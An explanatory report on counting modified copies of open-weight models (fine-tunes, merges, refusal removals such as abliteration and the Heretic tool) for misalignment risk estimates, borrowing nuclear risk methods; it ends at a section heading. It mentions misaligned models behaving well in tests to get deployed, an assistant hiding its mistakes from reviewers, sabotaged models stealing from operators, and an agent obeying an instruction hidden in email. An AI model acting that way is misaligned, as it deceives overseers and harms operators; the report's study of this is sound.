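# Counting modified copies of open-weight models in estimates of misalignment risk

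## What a deployment-counted risk estimate is, and where derivatives enter it

A deployment-counted risk estimate puts a number on the danger from misaligned AI. The assessor lists the AI systems that people are running or will soon run, judges how likely each one is to be misaligned, and uses those judgements to calculate the probability that at least one misaligned system is running. A misaligned deployment here means a running system that pursues or favours ends that neither its developer nor its operator intended, and that has enough capability and access to do serious harm. The estimate can be no better than the list. A developer that keeps a model on servers it controls can write the list itself, and the list will be short. But if anyone can copy and alter the model, nobody has a full list, and two careful assessors can disagree by a factor of a thousand about how long it is.

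### Open weights and the four kinds of derivative

A language model consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. An open-weight model, such as those in Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families, is one whose weights the developer publishes, so that anyone can download, run and change it. The version that the developer first publishes is the original release. Other people then post their own versions on hubs, which are websites that host model files, such as Hugging Face. Any published model made from the weights of the original release is a derivative, and the original and all its derivatives form a lineage. The developer cannot recall downloaded files and generally does not learn where they run.

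Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as medical questions or Korean fiction. It changes the weights, usually by small amounts, and the model gets better at the chosen task or responds in a different manner. It can also change other behaviour, including behaviour the fine-tuner never thought about. Some fine-tuners publish a complete new set of weights, while others publish only a small file of adjustments that the user applies to the original weights.

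Refusal removal has a narrower aim, which is to suppress a model's trained tendency to decline certain requests while preserving its knowledge and skills as far as possible. Methods such as abliteration do this by changing the model's weights. The resulting model answers more requests, but that does not mean it has goals of its own.

A merge combines the weights of two or more models without new training. The simplest method averages each weight across the models. Merging tends to work when the models share an ancestor, because their weights then correspond. The merged model blends its parents' behaviour in a way that nobody trained for directly.

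A derivative can also be a repackaging, made by storing the weights at lower numerical precision so that they fit on a smaller computer, converting the file to another format, or uploading a second copy. Lower precision can change some answers, but the person repackaging the model intends to keep its behaviour the same. Here, "modification" means any derivative whose maker deliberately changed its behaviour, whether by fine-tuning, merging or refusal removal.

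### How nuclear engineers estimate accidents too rare to count

A deployment-counted estimate borrows from a technique called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) identifies the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1975, as the first large-scale use of PRA's main tools. The analyst starts from an initiating event, a disturbance of normal running such as a burst pipe or the loss of outside power, and draws an event tree of what could happen next. At each branch a safety system works or fails, and each path ends in a safe recovery or in damage to the reactor core. To get the chance of failure at a branch, the analyst draws a fault tree, which works backwards from the failure to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it.

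The Union of Concerned Scientists' *PRA Nuclear Power Safety* gives an example in which a reactor loses its normal supply of feedwater, and any one of five systems might provide enough water to keep the core cool. The probabilities that each system fails to do so are 0.95, 0.26, 0.12, 0.32 and 0.28. Core damage requires all five to fail, so the analyst multiplies these probabilities to get a 0.003, or 0.3%, chance of core damage given the loss of feedwater. Multiplying that by how often feedwater is lost gives the frequency of this one sequence. Adding up the frequencies of all such sequences, from every initiating event, gives the plant's core damage frequency.

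The NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* (2020) distinguishes three levels of analysis, and analysts can stop after any of them. Level 1 ends at core damage. Level 2 follows the response of the containment, the structure around the reactor, to find how often radioactivity escapes. Level 3 estimates injuries and contaminated land, which depend on wind, rainfall, evacuation and how many people live nearby. The Level 2 event of most interest is a large early release, in which much of the radioactive material in the containment escapes through a breach or a bypass within hours of the accident.

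Public safety is a Level 3 matter, but regulators do much of their work with Level 1 and Level 2 numbers. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, explains that estimating health risks directly takes more work and resources than estimating core damage and large early release. Core damage thus became a surrogate end state, an intermediate event whose probability analysts estimate in place of the final harm. Hossein Nourbakhsh's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (NRC, 2025) reports that in 1993 the commission's advisory committee supported two targets as an adequate stand-in for the commission's health objectives. Core damage should happen no more than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and the containment should fail in no more than one in ten of those cases. Together, the targets allow at most one core damage accident with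 a failed containment per 100,000 reactor-years.

Core damage suits this role for three reasons that also apply in other fields. First, it precedes most of the ways a reactor could hurt many people, so an analyst who estimates it well misses little of the risk. Second, it is observable, and the NRC's questions and answers on PRA list estimates that other analysts made from actual accidents, including Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Third, engineers can study how a containment behaves after core damage and so bound the harm that follows.

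The NRC had trouble with another candidate surrogate that lacked these properties. Its 1986 safety policy contained a guideline of at most one "large release" per million reactor-years but did not define the term exactly. The staff spent years looking for a definition, then concluded in 1993 that at that frequency any definition would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was meant to represent. The commission let them stop. The advisory committee had warned that a surrogate should simplify the goal above it without becoming so conservative that it amounts to a new policy. An AI risk assessor could make the same mistake by counting every chatbot with a slightly wrong objective as the end state, which would be a far stricter standard than catastrophe. To avoid this, the definition of a misaligned deployment requires enough capability and access to do serious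 harm.

### Misaligned deployment as the surrogate

An intermediate event is even more necessary for AI, because the final harm has never happened. That harm is usually called *loss of control*, a state in which people can no longer constrain, reverse or halt what AI systems do. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes it as one of the hardest AI risks to analyse concretely, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) does not estimate how likely any particular scenario is. "A misaligned AI model is deployed" could serve as the intermediate event for loss of control, as core damage does for radiation. This approach borrows from nuclear practice and is not an established method in AI, where Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what good risk modelling consists of.

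The nearest thing to a published event tree for misalignment comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the funder Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith sets out six premises about the world by 2070 and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power would involve (65%).
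2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Building such systems so that they would not seek power in unintended ways, once deployed, is much harder than building ones that would but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
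6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022.

Carlsmith gives no separate probability for the deployment of a misaligned system, which falls between premises 3 and 4, but the 2021 figures imply a lower bound. Multiplying the first four gives a 13.5% chance that misaligned systems are deployed and do a trillion dollars of damage, so the chance that someone deploys a misaligned system at all must be at least that high. Multiplying the last two gives a 38% chance of catastrophe once the damage has occurred.

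The deployment count is a fairly good surrogate in terms of its place in the chain, but it has gaps. A system might escape from a test environment before anyone chose to deploy it, which Carlsmith calls unintentional deployment, and no list of published models would include it. The count also leaves out harm from people using AI for their own bad ends. Carlsmith excludes this harm, which matters a good deal for models without refusals, and an assessor who wants to include it needs a separate calculation.

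The surrogate event's weak point is that it is only partly observable. Engineers can establish after an accident that fuel has melted. An assessor can establish that a model is running but must largely infer whether it is misaligned, because a misaligned system may behave well in every test. Carlsmith argues that a sufficiently capable one would have reason to, since good behaviour is what gets it deployed.

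As for bounding the harm, the 38% is one person's judgement, and Carlsmith asks readers to treat all the numbers as tentative. The overall estimate ranged from about 1% to 40% when he tried low and high values for the premises. The 38% also describes the combined effect of all power-seeking systems, so an assessor cannot apply it to one fine-tuned model on a hub and multiply.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) stays closer to the nuclear method but changes the parts that do not fit AI. A neural network cannot be split into components with known failure rates, as a power grid can be split into generators, lines and breakers, and its behaviour can change after the assessment. Assessors instead work through a taxonomy of the system's "aspects", such as its capabilities, its knowledge, and the tools and access it has. They trace pathways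 forward from those aspects to harms in society, and backward from the harms. At each step they write down their assumptions. They place likelihood and severity in broad bands, for instance by order of magnitude, because no accident record would support a precise figure. The results go into a report card for the system.

### What the models leave open about copies

Both works are of limited help in assessing an open-weight lineage. For simplicity, Carlsmith treats deployment as a single point in time, like a product launch, while granting that it can be gradual. For an open-weight release, that point could be when the developer publishes the weights, when a stranger publishes a fine-tuned version a month later, or when a company starts using that version in its accounts department a month after that.

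Carlsmith's definition of alignment makes the difficulty sharper. A system is aligned in the practical sense if it does not seek power in unintended ways on the inputs it will actually receive. It may not stay aligned if someone alters it by means other than those inputs, such as further training. Carlsmith says that such interventions need guarding against too, and describes what they alter as the system "(or, a new version of it)". This leaves open whether the altered model is the same system or a new one, which is the main thing one would want to know when counting derivatives.

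Under the practical definition, alignment depends on circumstances, so identical weights could be harmless behind a homework website and dangerous with access to a company's payment system. Jackson and colleagues likewise focus on the AI system, meaning the model with its tools and interfaces, rather than the model alone. On that view, one unmodified file can account for many entries in the count.

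Wisakanto and colleagues mention fine-tuning as one way a model's decision-making gets rewritten, which explains why past failure rates are a poor guide. In their introduction, they present this as a difficulty in assessing a system and give no rule for when a fine-tuned copy needs its own report card. A cautious assessor might prepare one for every modification, but a large lineage would then require many report cards.

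### "A given deployment" and "at least one"

The question of copies involves an ambiguity about what is being estimated. It could be the chance that a given deployment is misaligned, or the chance that at least one deployment anywhere is. The two are easy to confuse because the same sentence, "there is a 2% chance that a misaligned model is deployed", can express either.

Carlsmith's third premise concerns the difficulty of building aligned systems and does not specify how many systems are misaligned. Participants in a workshop on a probability model built from the six premises read it as implying both that at least one powerful system somewhere is misaligned and that any given deployed system has a reasonable chance of being misaligned. Several wanted to split the premise in two. The fourth premise concerns the collective damage done by "some" deployed systems, so it fits the "at least one"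 reading.

Copying a model affects the two quantities differently. If someone uploads a hundred exact duplicates, the chance that a given copy is misaligned does not change, but the chance that at least one is misaligned may rise, depending on whether the copies could go wrong separately. Carlsmith makes a similar point about developers: having more of them makes it more likely that one fails, though the safety of their systems may be correlated. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, note that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies.

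Reactor analysts use different units for the risk from one reactor and the risk from a whole fleet. Core damage frequency is a rate per reactor-year, and the NRC treats the chance of an accident anywhere in the United States as a separate question. At one accident per 10,000 reactor-years, a fleet of 100 reactors would average one accident a century. The number of reactors is easy to agree on because they are large, licensed and few.

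Even so, counting rules have caused disputes. The highest estimate of core damage frequency that the NRC reviews is about 2 per 1,000 reactor-years, for boiling-water reactors with the older containment designs used at Fukushima. It is based on three accidents in 1,900 reactor-years, at Fukushima units 1, 2 and 3, all caused by the same earthquake and tsunami. Counting them as one accident would lower the estimate to about 0.5 per 1,000. The NRC objects that the higher estimate wrongly treats the three accidents as independent and the reactors as interchangeable.

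Derivatives raise the same problem on a much larger scale. Suppose a hypothetical lineage has one original release, 300 modifications and 2,000 repackagings. An assessor who counts lineages has one entry. Counting the original and each modification gives 301, and counting every published model gives 2,301. If the assessor assigns each entry a one-in-a-thousand chance of being misaligned and treats the entries as independent, the estimated chance that at least one is misaligned is 0.1%, 26% or 90%, depending only on the counting rule.

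## Listing the derivatives and removing duplicates

Applying a counting rule requires a list of derivatives, and no hub publishes a complete one. Derivatives of a popular model are scattered across many accounts, whose owners name their uploads as they please and often do not say which model they started from. To build an inventory, the assessor searches for candidates, crawls the accounts of prolific publishers, classifies the results, traces each entry to its parent and removes duplicates. This sequence combines methods from several studies of model hubs, none of which was designed to estimate misalignment risk, and it is not an established standard.

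The most detailed recent example is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (September 2026). It covers models that people modified to remove refusals and posted on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, and examines who makes and distributes them.

### Finding candidates

The easiest place to start is with what uploaders declare. On Hugging Face, they can name the parent model and label their own as a fine-tune, adapter (a small file of adjustments), merge or quantization (a copy stored at lower precision). An assessor can follow these links down from the original release to build a family tree. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) did this for all 1.86 million models then on the hub. In one of its examples, the tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 contained 147 models over five generations. The original had 18 direct children (13 quantized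 copies and five fine-tunes), and only two of the fine-tunes had descendants. An assessor who stopped at the direct children would have found 18 of the 146 derivatives.

Declared links miss copies whose uploaders left the field blank, so the assessor also needs to search by keyword. 10a Labs searched for 43 terms that strongly suggest refusal removal and 12 that suggest it only in context, including Chinese and Japanese terms. It also crawled everything posted by 15 prolific producers and searched the hub's datasets. These searches found 17,727 candidate repositories (individual pages on the hub, with their files).

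A list of search terms can be too broad or too narrow. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, used 18 terms, including "roleplay", "freed" and "unlock", which also match models that refuse as much as ever. A narrower list misses models whose makers do not say what they changed. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a study of criminal uses of these models, describe a model whose page names a training set of toxic answers but does not mention its safeguards. They found such cases by drawing a graph of links among models and datasets, then training a neural network to infer an unlabelled model's status from its neighbours. Hugging Face's own warnings would have helped little, because they covered only 16.5% of the models the study identified.

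Search terms also go out of date. In late 2025 the developer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released Heretic, a free tool that automates abliteration. 10a Labs found no models made with it in October 2025 and 132 in November. A list of search terms fixed in October would have missed any page that mentioned only the tool's name. To catch such gaps, the assessor can record how many entries each term finds that the others miss, and read a sample of new pages for unfamiliar words. Sokhansanj ran each term separately and kept the results, which makes this kind of audit possible. Truncated results are easier to spot because Hugging Face's interface returns at most 1,000 models per list. A search with exactly 1,000 results is probably incomplete, and the assessor has to page through the rest, as Laufer and colleagues did.

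Crawling a publisher's account finds models that keyword searches miss, but it can also bring in many irrelevant ones. For example, of the more than 26,000 models the account RichardErkhov had posted, 364 were repackagings of models without refusals. Crawling only the large accounts also overstates their share, because the search covers all of their models but only the keyword matches from other accounts.

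### Sorting the candidates

10a Labs had GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, assign each candidate repository to one of five categories. GPT-5 rejected 5,367 (30.3%) as false hits. The other 12,360 were 3,471 "original uncensored models" (modifications, not original releases), 8,164 compressed redistributions (repackagings), 547 merges and 178 datasets for removing safeguards.

Each original has about 2.4 repackagings on average, though the ratio varies widely. Other people made roughly 1,800 repackagings of the 192 originals from one producer, huihui-ai, which is more than nine per original. Originals from all other producers average fewer than two. Three accounts (mradermacher, Triangle104 and RichardErkhov) posted 52% of all the repackagings. The production of originals is much less concentrated. Of at least 1,055 producers, 61% had posted only one model. A few partly automated pipelines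 can therefore add thousands of entries to an inventory without changing how any model behaves.

New originals appeared at about 89 a month in the 22 months before Heretic's release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. In the first quarter of 2026, producers used Heretic for 54% of new originals. At that share, other methods would still have produced around 155 a month, well above the old rate. Heretic may therefore not explain the whole rise, though it could explain more than these figures indicate, because 21% of all originals carry no sign of the technique used.

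These figures imply roughly 800 Heretic originals by early March 2026. According to The Insider (2026), a Russian news outlet, Weidmann told the *Financial Times* for a May report that more than 3,500 models had been made with the tool. Two more months of production would explain part of the difference, and repackagings would explain more if Weidmann's figure includes them.

Classification is the weakest point in 10a Labs' design. GPT-5 sorted each entry once, and nobody compared the results with a hand-labelled sample. 10a Labs therefore has no figure for precision (the share of accepted entries that belong on the list) or recall (the share of entries belonging on the list that GPT-5 accepted). The 30.3% is the share of entries GPT-5 rejected, including any it rejected by mistake.

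Lin and colleagues measured precision and recall on 2,436 models whose status they had already established. Keyword matching averaged 83% precision and 74% recall. Llama 3.3, a Meta language model, reached 88% and 85% by reading each model's description, and their own graph method reached about 99% on both. Real listings are harder to classify than this test set, in which half of the models came from a directory of uncensored models or carried an "uncensored" tag, and the other half came from official organisations whose model descriptions mentioned safety training.

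An assessor can measure the classifier's errors by checking random samples of accepted and rejected entries by hand. The corrected count is then

corrected count = accepted entries × precision ÷ recall.

If precision were 90% and recall 80%, for example, 10a Labs' count of 3,471 originals would rise to about 3,900. This corrects for sorting mistakes but not for models the search never found.

Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count fish in a lake, can estimate how many modified models a search missed. It needs two lists compiled independently. Suppose one search finds 2,000 modifications, another finds 1,500, and 1,000 appear in both. The second search found half of the first list, so its 1,500 modifications are presumably about half of the total, which would be about 3,000. Together the searches found 2,500, which leaves about 500 unseen. If both searches use similar keywords,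 they will miss the same obscure models and the estimate will be too low. None of the hub studies discussed here uses this method.

Even a perfect search of Hugging Face would miss modified models posted only elsewhere. 10a Labs did not search the Chinese hub ModelScope, private repositories or direct downloads. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models they had identified on Hugging Face had also spread to five other platforms, though the main problem with those copies is double counting.

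### Why published counts disagree

Journalists usually report simpler counts, taken from the hub's own labels. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports more than 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models...* (2026), published in *Transformer*, reports more than 6,500 in July under three labels.

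| Source | Count | Date of count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 11,598 | July 2025 | Text models found through 15 terms, 41 names of mainstream models and two smaller sources; includes repackagings and some models that never had refusals |
| Sokhansanj | 8,608 | By October 2025 | Repositories found through 18 terms, with doubtful cases kept |
| 10a Labs | 12,360 | Early March 2026 | Repositories posted since January 2024; includes repackagings and 178 datasets |
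| NPR | over 6,000 | May 2026 | Models listed as abliterated |
| Stokel-Walker | over 6,500 | July 2026 | Models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or heretic |

The July 2025 and July 2026 counts measure different things, which explains why the number of these models appears to have nearly halved while production was rising fast. The later figures depend on labels that uploaders chose, so they leave out models that other methods would catch. NPR's tenfold rise is also a poor guide to overall growth, since some of it probably reflects producers switching from fine-tuning to abliteration.

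The two largest counts are easier to reconcile. Lin and colleagues classed 8,647 of their models as compressed versions, which leaves 2,951. Removing repackagings and datasets from 10a Labs' total leaves 4,018. Some differences remain because Lin and colleagues include models from before 2024 and early releases such as GPT-J and Mistral 7B, which have no safeguards to remove. In an inventory of derivatives, these early releases belong at the top of their own lineages.

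Creation dates also need checking. According to Laufer and colleagues, Hugging Face began recording them on 2 March 2022 and gave that date to every model already on the hub. Lin and colleagues list the first 36 of their models under that date. A growth curve drawn from the raw dates would therefore begin with a false spike.

A community-run catalogue also lists more than 15,000 models as abliterated, including some that are fine-tuned or repackaged. An assessor could use it as the second list in a capture-recapture estimate after checking a sample of its entries. The total should not go into a risk estimate before that check.

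### Tracing each entry to its parent

Anyone assessing a release has to know which entries descend from it. The declared parent field shows this for many models, but uploaders may leave it blank, fill it in wrongly or name a grandparent instead of the parent. Description pages often don't help identify the parent either. Laufer and colleagues found that a third of all models had no description page, and that a derivative's page was on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of derivatives had text marked as automatically generated.

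A model's configuration file helps catch some wrong labels, because it records the architecture and often the name of the base model, which can be compared with the declared parent. But only 5,294 of the 11,598 models that Lin and colleagues identified had one.

When labels are missing, an assessor can compare the models' weights. Fine-tuning usually changes weights so little that a derivative's weights stay much closer to its parent's than to an unrelated model's. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz et al., 2024) used simple properties of the weights to reconstruct a family graph of more than 500 models without labels. The method is better at identifying a model's family than at determining how models within a family are related. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) tested it on a large set of image models and found that small differences between derivatives of the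 same parent were hard to detect and could cause errors in the reconstruction.

Two models might also have similar weights because their developers trained them in the same way on the same data. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) addresses this with a statistical test that gives a p-value, the probability of a match at least that close if the models had independent origins. The researchers trained two models with the same architecture and data but different random starting weights and data order. They compared the models at four points in training, up to 18 billion tokens (word fragments). The p-values were spread widely, as expected for unrelated models, so the similar training did not make these two appear related.

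Some models are available only through an online service that keeps the weights hidden. For these, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, compare outputs. They send the suspected derivative and a candidate parent the same random prompts, chosen so that the next word is hard to guess. The similarity score is

μ = (number of prompts on which both models give the same next token) ÷ (number of prompts).

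A high μ is weak evidence of descent on its own, because unrelated models also agree quite often. The test therefore also computes μ for a set of control models. It reports descent only if the candidate parent matches the derivative better than every control does, by a margin that is statistically significant at the 5% level.

Nikolić and colleagues tried this on two sets of models from Hugging Face, with more than 600 models in total. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the links the test reported were correct (its precision). It found 89% of the true links in one set and 82% in the other. Using more prompts found more links but lowered precision, because the test also flagged models that were alike for other reasons, such as similar training data. When the tester checked for descent from one parent chosen in advance, precision was close to 100%.

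These error rates are good enough to fill gaps in an inventory. 10a Labs could not identify the base model behind 777 of its 12,360 repositories. If the test worked as well on those, it would leave between 85 and 140 unidentified. The real number may be higher, because none of the tested models had more than four billion parameters (individual weights), and Nikolić and colleagues did not try the test on models whose origin had been deliberately disguised. Heavy fine-tuning can also hide the link between a model and its base.

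A merge has at least two parents, so a lineage that contains merges is not a tree. Laufer and colleagues therefore exclude merges from their main analysis. They expect that nearly all models on the hub could end up in one connected network if merging becomes common enough. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) proposes a more general map, in which each model is a point and each change to its weights is an arrow from the old model to the new one, so a merge has several arrows leading into it.

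Lin and colleagues describe a merge that combined six models, including two that already lacked refusals, in three stages. The assessor should enter such a model once in the overall inventory and mark it as part of every lineage it draws on. The lineage totals will then add up to more than the overall total, so nobody should sum them.

### From repositories to distinct modifications

To remove duplicates, the assessor has to check whether two entries contain the same modification. A shared origin does not make them duplicates, because every derivative of a release has the same origin.

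The assessor can easily find exact copies by computing a short fingerprint, or hash, of each weight file, because identical files have identical hashes. A repackaging contains different numbers from the model it came from, so its hash differs. The assessor must link it to that model through its declared parent or its name, or convert both files to a common format and check that they differ by no more than rounding error. Two people who use the same tool and settings may also separately produce nearly identical modifications, which the assessor can detect only by comparing the weights.

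The hobbyist DreamFast compared 23 popular variants of one Google release in *Gemma4 e4b abliterlitics* and found two pairs with identical or nearly identical weights and four variants that were not refusal removals. Removing duplicates at the same rate would reduce 10a Labs' count of 3,471 originals by about 300. This figure is only an illustration, since 23 popular models are a small and unrepresentative sample.

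| Step, using 10a Labs' figures | Entries left |
|---|---|
| Search results | 17,727 |
| Remove false hits | 12,360 |
| Remove datasets | 12,182 |
| Group each repackaging with the model it came from | 4,018 |
| Remove duplicate originals (illustrative rate) | about 3,700 |

The assessor should move the mislabelled variants to the right category and keep them in the final figure, because a fine-tuned model is a modification even if it still refuses requests.

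Grouping the repackagings makes by far the largest difference, and it assumes that the source of each one is also on the list. That will sometimes be false, because a producer may have deleted the source or never posted it in uncompressed form. The 777 repositories of unknown origin are mostly repackagings of this kind. Counting each as a separate modification would raise the 4,018 to about 4,800, a rough upper limit before duplicates are removed. The assessor should also keep a record of the grouped repackagings, since they affect how widely a modification is used, but not the number of modifications.

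Each of these totals covers more than one lineage. By 10a Labs' percentages, about 30% of the repositories derive from Alibaba's Qwen models, a family of many separate releases in different versions and sizes. Laufer and colleagues treat two sizes of Qwen 1.5 as separate lineages because the developer published each as its own base model. To get the figure for one release, an assessor has to filter by that release and then add the modifications unrelated to refusals, which 10a Labs did not collect. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that 7% of Hugging Face downloads go to models at least two rounds of derivation from their origin, so the filter has to follow the whole chain of parents.

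### Forecasting derivatives before release

A developer deciding whether to publish weights has no derivatives to list yet, so it needs a forecast. None of these studies offers a tested forecasting method, but their figures support a rough one.

For any release that attracts attention, the assessor can treat at least one refusal removal as close to certain and concentrate on forecasting how many there will be. Weidmann told the *Financial Times* that he had removed the refusals from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. One producer in 10a Labs' data, MuXodious, used Heretic on models from 72 base families in 79 days.

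The assessor needs a reference class of earlier releases with similar size, licence and popularity, and an inventory of each taken the same length of time after release. Size matters because 41% of the entries in 10a Labs' data have between three and eight billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a laptop or home graphics card. Popularity can shift quickly. Models from Chinese developers were the base for 1% of new copies with refusals removed in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, largely because of Qwen.

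Suppose three comparable releases attracted 20, 60 and 400 refusal removals in their first year. The median is 60 and the average is 160, but the assessor should carry the whole range forward because one very popular release can account for most of the total. If all three came out before Heretic, the assessor also needs to adjust the numbers upward, because monthly production across the hub rose by a factor of 3.8 after the tool appeared. The factor for any one release could be lower, since some of that rise may reflect a larger supply of new models to modify. Multiplying the median by 1 to 3.8 gives 60 to about 230 refusal removals. At 2.4 repackagings each, that is roughly 140 to 550 repackagings. Other kinds of fine-tune and merges need their own reference counts.

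The timing matters too if the risk estimate covers a fixed period. Laufer and colleagues found that the ten largest families on Hugging Face grew along S-curves, slowly at first, then fast, then levelling off. A common formula for such a curve is

N(t) = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))),

where N(t) is the number of derivatives at time t, K is the eventual total, r sets how fast growth happens and t₀ is the moment when half of the total has appeared. The assessor can take r and t₀ from the reference releases and K from the range above. The ten largest families are exceptional successes, so their values of K would be far too high for an ordinary release.

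After publication, the assessor can replace the guesses with data, but not immediately, because before t₀ the curve looks much like exponential growth and very different values of K fit the early counts almost equally well. In the first weeks, it is more reliable to compare the new release's count at 30 days with the reference releases' counts at the same age. If the new count is three times as high, the assessor should raise the forecast without waiting for growth to slow.

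## Deciding which derivatives are misaligned and which only refuse less

An inventory of modified models does not show how many are misaligned. The best-documented modifications are refusal removals, and a model without refusals can be very useful to a criminal without having goals of its own. If the assessor counts every such model as a misaligned deployment, the total will mostly measure how popular refusal removal is.

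### Sorting derivatives by whose ends they serve

A derivative can be dangerous because of its users, its maker or a change that nobody intended. The assessor needs to distinguish these causes, and four groups are enough to do so. The groups are a working classification, not an established standard.

An *unrestricted* model carries out almost any request from anyone but otherwise behaves much like its parent model. If someone uses it to write a phishing email, this is misuse, because the goal came from the user.

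An *accidentally altered* model has new dispositions, or tendencies to act in certain ways across many situations, that nobody wanted, including its developer and whoever modified it. For example, a company might fine-tune a model on the company's code and get an assistant that hides its mistakes from the staff who check its work. If the assistant also has enough capability and access to do serious harm, it is a misaligned deployment.

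A *sabotaged* model is one that somebody deliberately trained towards harmful ends. If the saboteur also runs it, the operator intended the harm, so this is misuse again. If a stranger downloads it believing it is an ordinary coding assistant, the operator did not intend the harm. The definition of a misaligned deployment also refers to the developer, so the assessor has to decide who that is. If the developer is whoever modified the model, a model secretly trained to steal from its operators would not count, because its developer intended the theft. It makes more sense to treat whoever made the original release as the developer. The model then counts whenever its operator does not know about the sabotage.

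An *effectively unchanged* model has the same relevant dispositions and refusals as its parent. Most repackagings of an original release belong in this category, and probably many fine-tunes too. Such a model can still be misaligned, but it would have inherited the misalignment from its parent.

A derivative modified to remove refusals can belong to more than one group, since the same change to the weights might also alter other behaviour. The maker's label does little to show which groups it belongs to.

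### Whether an unrestricted model should count

There is a case for counting unrestricted models as misaligned in the literal sense. For example, an anonymous user might ask a public chatbot built on one for help with a fraud and get it. The original developer trained the model to decline such requests, and the operator may only have wanted a less prudish chatbot. The chatbot has then served an end that neither of them intended, and the harm to the victim is the same whether it is classed as misuse or misalignment.

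10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that integrate, recommend or default to a model without refusals. It classified 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious because their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware.

Some unrestricted models also seem to go beyond compliance. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at the counterterrorism research centre NCITE, told NPR that some abliterated models respond to a bomb plan with bubbly enthusiasm, and he worried about the effect on an isolated person. The enthusiasm may not be new. Many chatbots respond the same way to a plan for a birthday party, and removing refusals could simply extend that manner to bomb plans.

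An argument against counting derivatives that only refuse less is that the amount of misuse depends on how many people want to do harm and what the best available model lets them do. One good unrestricted model can serve all of them. A second adds little unless it is more capable or easier to run, so the number of models is a poor measure of the danger.

Counting derivatives that only refuse less would also make the estimate useless for comparing releases. Nearly every popular open-weight model soon has a version without refusals, so the chance of "at least one misaligned deployment" would be close to 100% for all of them, whether or not the original was well aligned. As a surrogate, that probability would be far too strict, like the NRC's "large release" guideline. The later steps of the calculation would also fail, because Carlsmith's 38% chance of catastrophe applies to systems that seek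 power on their own, not to models that wait for instructions.

Some operators want this behaviour for defensible reasons. NPR mentions cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks. 10a Labs classified the other 75% of the applications as ambiguous, meaning they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

The case against counting unrestricted models as misaligned is stronger. They belong in a separate misuse estimate, and should enter the misalignment estimate only if there is evidence that their dispositions also changed. Agents that read material from outsiders are harder to classify. If an agent with access to a company's payments obeys an instruction hidden in an incoming email, it is pursuing a goal its operator did not intend. Whether this can happen depends on the whole system and its access, so the assessor has to judge each deployment separately and cannot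 determine it from the weights alone.

### What compliance tests measure

Most of the published evidence on modified models concerns compliance, the share of harmful requests that a model carries out. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj put 50 unsafe prompts to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. In the journal version of October 2025, the modified models complied with 80.0% on average and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. The figures in the September preprint were 74.1% and 18.8%, so comparing 74.1% with 19.2% mixes the two versions. The journal also published a two-page annotation in January 2026, which is worth checking before quoting these figures.

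The gap is too large to come from scoring errors. GPT-5 scored the answers, and its compliance scores matched Sokhansanj's own on 99.7% of a random sample of 300. The size of the effect is less certain because the modified and unmodified models are not matched pairs. One unmodified model, a DeepSeek distillation of Qwen, already complied with 39% of the prompts. At least three of the five unmodified models have a direct descendant among the 20 modified ones, and Sokhansanj published the raw answers, so an assessor could redo part of the comparison by matching each of those models with its descendants.

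The prompts also vary widely in content. Some are requests for instructions on making drugs or defrauding the elderly. Others, such as a request for a poem praising Tibetan independence, are unsafe only by Chinese regulatory standards.

Even a perfect version of this test would measure refusal, not goals, because in every prompt a user asks for something and the model either provides it or doesn't. A model with no goals of its own could comply with everything, so a high score is weak evidence of misalignment. A low score gives little reassurance, because a misaligned model could refuse every request for bomb instructions while deceiving its operator about something else.

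Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, offer a better measure of misuse, because it also takes account of what a model knows. They define

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on questions about dangerous fields × compliance with dangerous requests.

The safety gap is the increase in this score when someone removes the safeguards. Suppose a model answers 60% of the knowledge questions correctly and its compliance rises from 10% to 90%. Its score, the product of the two rates, rises from 0.06 to 0.54 although its knowledge hasn't changed. Dombrowski and colleagues found that the gap widened with size in the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, since larger models have more knowledge that refusals can block. This is a good reason to worry more about misuse of large releases, but it doesn't suggest that large releases without refusals have worse goals.

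### Side effects of refusal removal

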